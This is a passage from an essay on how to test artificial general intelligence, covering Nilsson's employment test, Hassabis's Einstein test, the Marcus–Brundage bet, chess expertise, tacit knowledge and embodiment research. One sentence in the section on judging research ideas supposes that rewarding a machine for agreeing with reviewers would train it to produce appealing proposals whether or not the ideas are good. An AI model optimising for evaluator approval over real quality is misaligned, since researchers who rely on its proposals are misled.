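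In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an *employment test* that measures progress by the fraction of jobs people ordinarily do for pay that machines can do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), a survey of definitions by a California research institute, describes it as more demanding than making coffee in an unfamiliar house or earning a university degree. The jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine would need a body to pass the whole test.

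Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each job. This makes his standard fairer to people, since most could have learned many of these jobs, even though nobody does thousands.

A job can also disappear without any machine acquiring the worker's ability. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, points out that new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did. Supermarkets, for example, replaced some cashiers by having customers scan their own shopping. Measuring machines' abilities by counting automated jobs would credit the scanner with work that customers now do.

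### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel prize in 2024, has long asked whether a system that plays Go could have invented the game. He proposed a more specific test in an interview that Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* dates to 17 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could independently reach something like general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI.

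Hassabis's wording makes success sufficient for AGI, but not necessary. NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (The Einstein Test in Artificial Intelligence) goes further, saying that a system which fails is just a clever tool for search and statistics. That doesn't follow, and nearly all the physicists of 1911 failed too, even though they had general intelligence.

The choice of 1911 also makes the test closer to finishing a research programme than to starting one. By then Einstein had published special relativity, realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and calculated that gravity bends light, though his figure was half the correct one. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would start with all of this. It would have to do the next four years of work, in which Einstein learned the geometry of curved spaces with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann,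 published a theory with him in 1913 that turned out to be wrong, and replaced it in November 1915.

Hassabis's colleague Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that machines would fail at the start. He thinks language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deriving consequences from assumptions, but lack a way to invent a new kind of explanation. A model learns by reducing the error between its predictions and the data, and Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. The one known anomaly was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy expects that a system that learned only by reducing error would have added the planet too.

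But according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy also accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. A training set that ends in 1911 contains some of those assumptions, so a system might pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy considers essential. An earlier cut-off would test that leap better.

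If the data didn't prompt Einstein to look for relativity, something else must have. The writer Ian Leslie suggests that great scientists have deep convictions about what the world must be like, which guide their search when the data don't. Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole, and Michael Faraday's Christian belief in an orderly creation helped lead him to the electromagnetic field. But these examples are all successes, and other scientists with equally firm convictions spent their careers on theories that failed. What looks like taste in a famous case may therefore partly be luck.

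Running the test is also difficult. AI Productivity describes an attempt with an even earlier cut-off. The developer trained a model on writing from before 1900, filtering out any mention of Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics. The developer also trained it on about 2,600 physics texts and 53,000 question-and-answer pairs, then asked it to explain the experimental results that led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity. The model showed occasional insight but no real understanding. This failure is hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1900 than today's leading models are trained on.

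Other researchers have designed versions that avoid some of these problems. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues test present-day models on known discoveries, rewritten as puzzles without the technical vocabulary so that a model can't simply recite the answer. But the model doesn't have to find the question, because whoever writes the puzzle has already done that. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) also propose having AI systems rediscover known breakthroughs, but they let a system ask for experiments and tell it if an experiment would have been impossible at the time. This is closer to real research because the system has to decide what it needs to find out.

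### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The list that Gary Marcus used to judge Astra comes from a bet he made with Miles Brundage on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but engineers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

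None of the ten tasks needs a body. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. These reasons are sensible for a bet, but they don't show that bodily skill is irrelevant to intelligence. The table's last two columns are a matter of judgment, since Marcus and Brundage classify the tasks only by how capable a person would need to be to do them.

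| Task | Needs expert judgment? | Needs long work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and know when to laugh | No | No |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel, beyond its literal text | No | No |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Some | No |
| 4. Learn a new video game and solve original puzzles in it | No | No |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Yes | Days or weeks |
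| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Yes | Weeks or months |
| 7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize | Yes | Usually years |
| 8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Yes | Months or years |
| 9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize | Yes | Usually years |
| 10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Yes | Sometimes |

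A system needs only eight successes to pass, so it can skip the scientific discovery, and research is therefore not a criterion. But only seven tasks remain without the books, the screenplays and the discovery, so a system has to succeed at no fewer than one of those three, each of which almost no human being has done. Marcus and Brundage call eight successes strong evidence, so the list works best as an indicator, and a system that managed only seven could still be generally intelligent.

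In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. When Astra came out in September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the bet's ten tasks (the remark appears in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). A few days later he acknowledged that Astra might succeed on one or two. Both statements come from a party to the bet, which may not be judged until after the end of 2027.

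Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to task 4, though those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. For task 10, the AGI Society notes that OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. This is impressive, but the test Marcus and Brundage suggested requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

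### The objection from ordinary people

The main objection to this kind of standard is a short argument:

1. Anyone who has general intelligence meets every criterion for it.
2. Most people never run a research programme.
3. Most people have general intelligence.

Running a research programme is therefore not a criterion. The argument is even stronger against requiring exceptional results. According to NewsNowGr, Elon Musk said that Hassabis's test defines superintelligence, because Einstein was an exception among human beings. A reader of the bet made the same objection to Marcus and Brundage about tasks 7 to 9. Wolf's story also supports the objection, since nobody would conclude from his disappointing start in research that he lacked general intelligence.

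However, the objection shows only that a system needn't have run a research programme, and leaves open whether it must be able to run one. This is because the second premise is about what people do. Most people never learn Finnish, for example, but this doesn't show that they couldn't.

One reply is that the standard is the human species, not any single person. Humanity as a whole produced relativity, so a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the same. But this standard requires one machine to match the combined achievements of billions of people, and it implies that no individual person is generally intelligent.

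The species also had many attempts. Suppose one in a thousand trained physicists, given what people knew in 1911, would have reached general relativity. A machine as good as a physicist picked at random would pass Hassabis's test about once in a thousand attempts, so one failure would be almost no evidence that a machine was worse than that. In a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A fair comparison with the species should therefore allow a machine many attempts. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and someone would still have to recognise the right theory among 999 wrong ones.

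A better reply is that general intelligence requires the *capacity* to learn such work. The Federal's *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash* reports that Hassabis defended human generality this way in an argument with LeCun, saying that people are general enough to learn an enormous range of tasks. This reply fits Nilsson's teachable machines, but it fits Hassabis's own test less well, because most physicists with excellent training never come close to Einstein.

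The capacity reply is much stronger when applied to sustained work. Every year universities admit students who have never done research, and many of them finish projects that last several years. Universities select those students, so this doesn't prove that most people could do the same. But people who keep farms and small businesses going for decades already have much of what the biologist needs.

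For machines, the reply must limit what counts as training. Engineers can retrain a model for almost any task, but a person who takes up research remains the same person and keeps most of what she knew before. A reasonable rule would let a machine learn from instruction, notes and its own mistakes, but wouldn't let engineers rebuild it for each job. The limits on cost and tailoring in the Marcus–Brundage bet serve a similar purpose.

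The remaining reply is that great research marks a higher level of AGI. Chen and colleagues take this approach by putting revolutionary discoveries in their superhuman tier, which has the advantage of still counting ordinary people as generally intelligent. The reply works well for exceptional results, which require more of an ability that many people have to some degree, but it is less convincing for sustained work. A machine that did every one-day task brilliantly but could never keep a plan going for a month would lack an ability that most adults have. Describing this as a lack of depth would hide the fact that the machine's range of abilities is incomplete.

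### One model, many agents or a laboratory

A scientific theory becomes accepted over years, through the work of more than one group. Even Einstein didn't establish general relativity alone. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that his calculation of Mercury's orbit explained something astronomers already knew. The theory also predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to check this.

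A standard that requires one machine to establish a new theory of nature is therefore higher than any human has met. The Einstein test requires only the theory, which Einstein had four years before the eclipse, so this objection doesn't defeat it. The objection is a bigger problem for task 9 and for most of biology, where researchers can't get far without instruments and colleagues.

The comparison could be between one model and one researcher, provided that both have notes, tools and a library, or between a group of AI agents and a research team or company. R&D World reported that Jensen Huang gave 100,000 agents no chance of building Nvidia. His remark may be a fair criticism of the agents as a company, but it does not show whether one agent is less intelligent than one employee, since no single person could build Nvidia either.

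Groups also make it harder to assign credit. According to the AGI Society, the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, so the proof isn't evidence that Astra could have found it. A group of agents could reasonably count as one system if it divides up the work and combines the results by itself. If people decide which agent does what, they supply part of the intelligence.

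Comparing whole laboratories makes this problem worse. The News International describes an experiment at Yale in which Anthropic's Claude chooses laser pulses to fire at a rubidium atom and collects the results, doing in one night what would take a person a week. But people chose the subject and built the apparatus so that a computer could control it. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* notes that many of OpenAI's researchers used to be scientists or mathematicians, so a company's discoveries may owe a lot to its staff.

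In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he used about 400 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and that the critic Peter Woit called the result a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory holds up, it will show what a physicist and a model can do together. Checking can also take more human effort than the machine saves. Sky News Arabia describes another case in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper in a few hours, and people then spent weeks verifying it.

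The fairest comparison would put a model in one researcher's place for several years, with the same colleagues, instruments and budget, and compare its work with that of a competent person in the same post. This would also answer Johnson's question about which humans a machine has to match, and with what tools. Good colleagues can make up for a weak researcher for a long time, so the testers would need to record who proposed each question and who noticed when a question was the wrong one to ask.

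## Whether intuition and tacit knowledge are separate abilities that can be tested

A nurse who calls the doctor before her patient's pulse changes might be using a faculty separate from reasoning, or she might be recognising a pattern she has met many times. If intuition is a separate faculty, a machine could lack it altogether, and it might be a criterion of general intelligence in its own right. But if intuition is recognition learned from practice, a machine that learns well may already have something like it.

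### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but that better moves occur to them. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner to find out what masters see on the board. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

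Chase and Simon also set up boards with the pieces placed at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master remembered real positions well because he saw them as a few familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, such as a castled king behind its pawns, not because he had a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon identified the chunks by timing the players. When a player put down two pieces within about two seconds of each other, the pieces were usually related, for example because one defended the other. After a longer pause, the next piece usually had little relation to the last. The master's first chunk in the middle-game positions contained 3.8 pieces on average, and the beginner's 2.4. If everyone can hold about the same number of chunks in mind, as the theory assumes, the players should have recalled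 equally many, but the master averaged 7.7 and the beginner 5.3. The master may have grouped some chunks into larger patterns, or worked out where certain pieces ought to be.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later work corrected their finding about random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, the strongest players would do better in 12 or more of the 13 less than 0.2% of the time. The advantage is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher, enough to take about 91% of the points in a match, recall about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one. This fits the recognition account, because a master knows more patterns and will sometimes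 find one by chance on a random board.

These experiments show that masters recognise more, but not directly that the familiar patterns bring good moves to mind, because the players were rebuilding positions rather than choosing moves.

### When intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions are often good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but found that they agreed about most things. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue reminds the expert of something stored in memory, and the memory provides the answer.

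Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first this knowledge was tacit, and the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers made it explicit by asking them about particular babies and drawing up a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Another team confirmed the findings at a second hospital and created a course to teach the signs to new nurses.

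According to Kahneman and Klein, an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough to provide cues that go with particular outcomes.
- The person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

A burning building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has had many chances to learn them. A stock trader may have as much experience, but if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

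Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. About half the students at the most selective American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

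The evidence also counts against a single faculty of intuition. Kahneman and Klein find that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals have it for some tasks but not for other, similar-looking ones. An auditor may have good judgment about unpaid invoices but poor judgment about signs of fraud. If intuition were a general faculty, auditors with good intuitions about invoices would much more often have good intuitions about fraud too. Some people pick up patterns faster than others, and Garry Kasparov saw things on a chessboard that other grandmasters missed, but these are differences in how well people learn and don't require a separate faculty.

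### The laser that nobody could build from a description

The sociologist Harry Collins found what looked like an excellent example of Polanyi's tacit knowledge in the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and other laboratories soon tried to build their own.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British and five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

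In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that the articles left out one requirement, a short wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. A long wire has a high inductance, which means that it resists rapid changes in current. A circuit diagram doesn't show wire length, so people who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser failed. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

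The experts didn't always know which details mattered. A source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes had to follow a precise mathematical curve, and one British group found them impossibly hard to make. But another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins later decided that he had been mixing several kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he separates three kinds by what stops people from putting the knowledge into words. The last column below, on how a machine might get each kind, is an addition to his account.

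| Kind | What keeps it tacit | Example | How a machine might acquire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, or don't realise that someone else needs to know it | The laser's wire must be short | From text, once somebody writes it down, or by experiment |
| Somatic | It depends on how a body works | Balancing on a bicycle | From measurements, or by practising with a body |
| Collective | It depends on the customs of a group | How irregular a loaf can be before a baker should reject it | Partly from text, examples and conversation |

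Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He now counts much of what the laser builders knew as relational, so his most famous example of tacit knowledge was largely something people could have put into words. The rule about the wire is now in print, where a language model can learn it. The next new device will have unwritten details too, but a machine that can experiment might discover them, as the Canadian inventors did. Somatic knowledge is harder to get from text, and hands-on laboratory skill raises further problems about bodies.

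Collins expects machines to have the most trouble with collective knowledge. He accepts that somebody may one day explain it scientifically, but doesn't think gradual progress from present knowledge will lead to that explanation. Much of it spreads through conversation within a group, and a model trained on text misses whatever nobody wrote down. For instance, physicists might ignore a strange paper because of what they have heard about its author over coffee.

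In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Simon Thorne argue that when language models improve at such judgments, it may be because people have written more for them to draw on, rather than because they reason better. They wrote a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, and gave it to a panel of people and a panel of models, which gave starkly different answers. Collins and Thorne expect the models to catch up soon, but would still credit the intelligence to the people whose writing the models learn from.

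This makes their conclusion very hard to test, because they treat the models' failures as evidence but not the models' later successes. People also learn from other people what their field takes seriously. A better objection is what Collins and Thorne call *overshadowing*. A familiar answer can appear so often in the written record that a model repeats it even when a small change to the question has made it absurd. For example, a model might advise the contestant in the Monty Hall problem to switch doors when the doors are made of glass and she can already see the prize behind hers.

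Human experts make related mistakes. Merim Bilalić and his colleagues gave strong chess players positions with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar win and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares relevant to the solution they had already found. Because recognition can mislead people as well as machines in this way, a good test should include familiar-looking problems with unfamiliar answers.

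### Measuring practical knowledge in people

Pothos and Widdows note that the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory of intelligence has three parts: analytical, creative and practical. In the 1980s, Sternberg and Richard Wagner tried to measure the practical part with questionnaires about tacit knowledge. One item describes a psychologist in her second year as an assistant professor who has published two unrelated articles and wants to become a leading figure in her field. The test-taker rates several possible next steps, such as improving her teaching, applying for a grant or starting a long project that might lead to a major theoretical paper. Ratings closer to those of successful professionals earn a better score.

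In a study of 45 managers on a leadership course, Wagner and Sternberg found that scores on their tacit knowledge inventory correlated at about 0.6 with performance in simulated management tasks, compared with about 0.4 for an IQ test. Sternberg took results like these as evidence that practical intelligence differs from *g*, the general factor in mental tests, and predicts success at least as well.

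Linda Gottfredson disputed both claims in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003). She argued that a few, often poorly documented studies of five occupations couldn't establish a second general ability, and that Sternberg and his colleagues had reported results selectively. She also argued that the inventories have not been shown to predict much across everyday life beyond what *g* already predicts. Sternberg defended his research in the same journal.

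Studying small groups of successful people is also a poor way to compare the inventories with IQ. Companies tend to promote capable managers, so managers' IQs vary less than other people's, which lowers the correlation between IQ and performance. Suppose the correlation is *r* in the whole population, and the standard deviation of IQ among managers is *u* times the population's. The correlation among managers is then roughly *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²). If *r* and *u* are both 0.5, it falls to about 0.28, so the IQ test would look weak even though it predicted performance quite well in the population.

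Gottfredson's case against a separate general ability is persuasive. Tacit knowledge of how a university or company works probably still helps people succeed there, but such knowledge seems specific to particular jobs, like the auditor's judgment about invoices.

A language model's scores on the inventories would be even harder to interpret. Its training data includes a great deal of career advice, so it might match the experts' ratings without being able to manage anyone. Psychologists also can't ask what its scores add to *g*, because *g* may not apply to machines.

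### How machines learned to judge positions

A machine can copy an expert's judgment without anyone explaining it. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple formula, a weighted sum of 11 test scores, to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same profile. The formulas therefore captured much of what made the clinicians' judgments useful.

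Playing board games well required far more complicated patterns. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, and experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices. AlphaGo later used neural networks to suggest moves in Go and estimate who was winning, though it also searched through possible continuations.

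*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a network that plays chess without looking through possible replies. The researchers took positions from ten million human games and used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to estimate the value of each legal move. They trained the network on about 15 billion of these estimates. In a new position, it estimates the value of each legal move and picks the best. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs. It sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in some of those positions.

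The network learned its quick judgment from Stockfish's slow search. People may acquire chess intuition in a similar way. Chase and Simon think that after years of practice, masters quickly perceive what they once had to work out by conscious reasoning. In both cases, intuition is a product of earlier calculation, not an alternative to it. A system with only the quick judgment may therefore do badly on positions its training didn't cover.

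A network may also learn the wrong cue. Fjelland gives the example of a system that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy but relied on the snow in the wolf pictures. The researchers had chosen the pictures to produce this mistake and see whether people would notice it. The example is still a useful warning to testers, because the system had a regular training environment and clear feedback but learned a regularity that had nothing to do with wolves.

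### Predicting experiments and judging ideas

A scientist's intuition is harder to test than a chess player's, because no program can evaluate judgments in biology as reliably as the chess engine Stockfish evaluates moves. One way to test it is to ask for predictions about experiments that someone has already done.

Luo and colleagues (2024) did this for neuroscience with a test called BrainBench. Each of its 200 main items pairs the genuine summary of a published paper with a version in which an expert has changed the result but kept the summary coherent. Language models picked the genuine version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the words of the two versions and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice, so the models didn't write out any reasoning.

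The models' accuracy fell sharply without the background and methods, so they were using more than the sentence containing the result. But choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result from scratch, and a genuine summary may contain clues that have little to do with the brain. In a follow-up, Luo and colleagues trained small models on neuroscience papers with all the characters in reverse order. These did about as well as models trained on the normal text, so their performance didn't depend on processing text in the order people read it.

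Research taste includes judging which ideas are worth trying. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could tell which of two ideas for improving AI had worked better in experiments. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 pairs with known results and given a tool for finding related papers, chose correctly 77% of the time. The test pairs came from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so it couldn't simply have recalled the results.

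The recognition account would predict this result. General knowledge of AI wasn't enough, but practice with clear feedback produced good judgment. Thousands of such comparisons provide far more feedback than any human researcher gets. A biologist who spends three years on a question may learn only that one idea failed, and perhaps not why. Researchers therefore often don't meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, and some of what they call taste may be confidence without much skill.

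Another experiment from 2025 gives a reason to suspect this. Si and colleagues had earlier found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas written by human experts. They then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas of both kinds, each of whom spent more than 100 hours on one project. When reviewers saw the results, the scores of the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the apparent advantage disappeared. The first reviewers had evidently been judging something other than how well the ideas would work out. A test that rewards a machine for agreeing with such reviewers would train it to produce proposals that appeal to them, whether or not the ideas are good.

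None of these tests requires a machine to choose its own question, so picking the better of two ideas is evidence of only part of a researcher's judgment.

### Four ways to test intuition

Current models often work through a problem in text before answering. A tester can turn this off, or use only the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, as BrainBench does. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models without written reasoning on fairly easy mathematics problems. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve about half of the problems that take a good student three and a half minutes. This figure is rough because an AI model estimated the human times. The result also shows that a model may still do a lot of calculation inside its network when it answers without written steps.

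Limiting the time helps test intuition in people because a chess player with five seconds can't calculate very far. A computer may get through millions of steps in that time, and faster hardware would change the result without changing the system's judgment. Limiting computation is better for comparing machines, though it has no obvious human equivalent. For practical purposes, a time limit should be based on the task, such as how soon a patient needs help.

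A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose one nurse is 75% sure about every patient, while another is 90% sure about half of them and 60% sure about the rest. If both are calibrated, both will be right about 75% of the time, but only the second can help the doctor decide whom to see first. So a test should measure both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither measure is specific to intuition, since careful reasoners should also know how sure to be.

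In a paired-choice test, the tester shows two options and asks which is better, so guessing gives 50% and marking is easy. This suits tacit knowledge because the test-taker doesn't have to explain the choice. But the options can differ in irrelevant ways, such as length or style, and testers have to keep these differences as small as they can.

Any of these tests needs a reasonable number of items. Suppose two groups, perhaps experts and models, answer *n* questions each and get 75% and 65% right. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

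√(0.75 × 0.25/*n* + 0.65 × 0.35/*n*) = √(0.415/*n*)

Researchers commonly ask for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Setting 0.10 = 1.96 × √(0.415/*n*) gives *n* ≈ 159.4, or about 160 answers per group. If the true difference is ten points, about half of all tests of this size will find a smaller one and miss the threshold. An 80% chance of reaching it requires about 326 answers per group.

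The comparison with human experts in the study by Wen, Si and colleagues appears to rest on a small sample. On ideas about language processing, their system scored 64.4% and the experts 48.9%, which match 29 and 22 correct answers out of 45. If that was the sample, and the two sets of answers were independent, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not enough to conclude that the system has better taste than experts. The system's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that it beats guessing.

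### An ability or a manner

People use "intuition" to mean either judging well in cases where nobody can state the rules, or judging quickly, without steps they can report. Only the first is an ability, because the second describes how a judgment is made and bad judgments can be made that way too. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5.

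A criterion that required judgments to be made intuitively would have odd results. The nurses who learned to name the signs of infection could now report their steps, but this did not make them less intelligent. Deleting the record of a machine's reasoning would not make it more intelligent either. And a system that reached its warnings by explicit reasoning would fail the criterion even if they were as accurate and timely as the nurse's and served patients just as well.

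The idea that intelligence needs intuition is still partly right. As Ryle argued, nobody can reason about which thought to have before every thought. A biologist can't list all possible explanations of a failed experiment and check each one, so the first few that occur to her have to be reasonably good. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan by recognizing the kind of situation they faced. They then used reasoning to test the plan, imagining how they would carry it out and changing it if they foresaw a problem.

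Any system that copes with open-ended problems using limited time and computing power probably needs some such sense of where to look. A system without it would already do badly on those problems, so a separate criterion would add nothing. To measure it directly, a tester could set problems with too many possibilities to check them all, and count how many bad ones the system tries before it finds a good one.

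## Whether thinking depends on a body, and how bodily skill is tested

Suppose a carpenter judges a board by flexing it. She may have needed her hands only to learn the skill (the development thesis), she may still think partly with them (the machinery thesis), or her skill may be one that a test of general intelligence should cover (the skill thesis). Evidence on the first two theses comes from animals and people with unusual bodies, senses or upbringings. The third is about what to test, and robots are now good enough to make that a practical question.

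### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs on a small lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its steps pulled the other along in a carrier. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten saw the view change because of its own movements. Held and Hein then placed each kitten at a "visual cliff", where one side looks like a small step down and the other like a long drop. The walking kittens chose the shallow side, and the riding kittens showed no sign of telling the two apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop normal visual skills.

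*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so riding hadn't simply made it afraid to move.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. One group suspected that the passengers had paid less attention, so they gave some riding kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive the cart by lifting their heads to work a switch. These kittens could tell the deep side from the shallow one even though they hadn't been able to walk around. Attention could also explain the one-eye result, if a kitten looked harder at its surroundings while walking.

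*Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another explanation, that the riding kittens saw depth normally but hadn't learned to connect what they saw with their movements. The cliff test can't rule this out because a kitten can only show that it sees depth by how it moves.

The kitten results therefore give the development thesis only modest support. Moving around seems to help an animal learn, perhaps because it holds the animal's attention, but looking at something interesting may be enough. The kitten with the switch was also rather like a coding agent, since it could act and see the result without walking anywhere.

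### Children who cannot walk

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. *Cognitive Impairment in Adult Patients with 5q-Associated Spinal Muscular Atrophy* explains that children with type 1 never sit independently, those with type 2 sit but never walk unaided, and those with type 3 learn to walk but may later need a wheelchair. If children had to explore on foot to become intelligent, those with type 2 should do clearly worse than those with type 3.

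Children with spinal muscular atrophy had normal intelligence, whichever type they had, in a study that von Gontard and colleagues published in 2002. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* compared 96 patients aged 6 to 18 (18 with type 1, 58 with type 2 and 20 with type 3) with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. The adolescent patients scored above the healthy groups, perhaps because they had spent years finding ways around their physical limits. But 128 of the 261 patients the researchers had identified were already dead, most of them with type 1, and some of the surviving type 1 children were on the borderline with type 2. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most severely affected children.

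*Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, a 2026 review, also finds that average IQ is usually in the normal range. Working memory and processing speed are lower, particularly in type 2, and in one study slower processing was correlated with greater motor impairment. This is hard to interpret because some standard speed tests require quick work with a pencil, so a weak hand would by itself lower the score.

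Children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 are more likely to have cognitive delays. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* gives two possible reasons. The missing protein may affect the brain as well as the nerves that control the muscles, or muscle weakness may keep the children from exploring. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

These studies show that children can develop general intelligence without walking, but not that they could do so without acting at all. A child who can't walk still chooses where to look, asks questions, and gets other people to bring things.

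### Recognising actions one cannot perform

Watching someone wave activates some of the movement plans that the watcher's brain would use to wave. According to motor simulation theories, people understand what others are doing through this silent imitation, which is the machinery thesis applied to a single ability. If these theories are right, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what others do with theirs.

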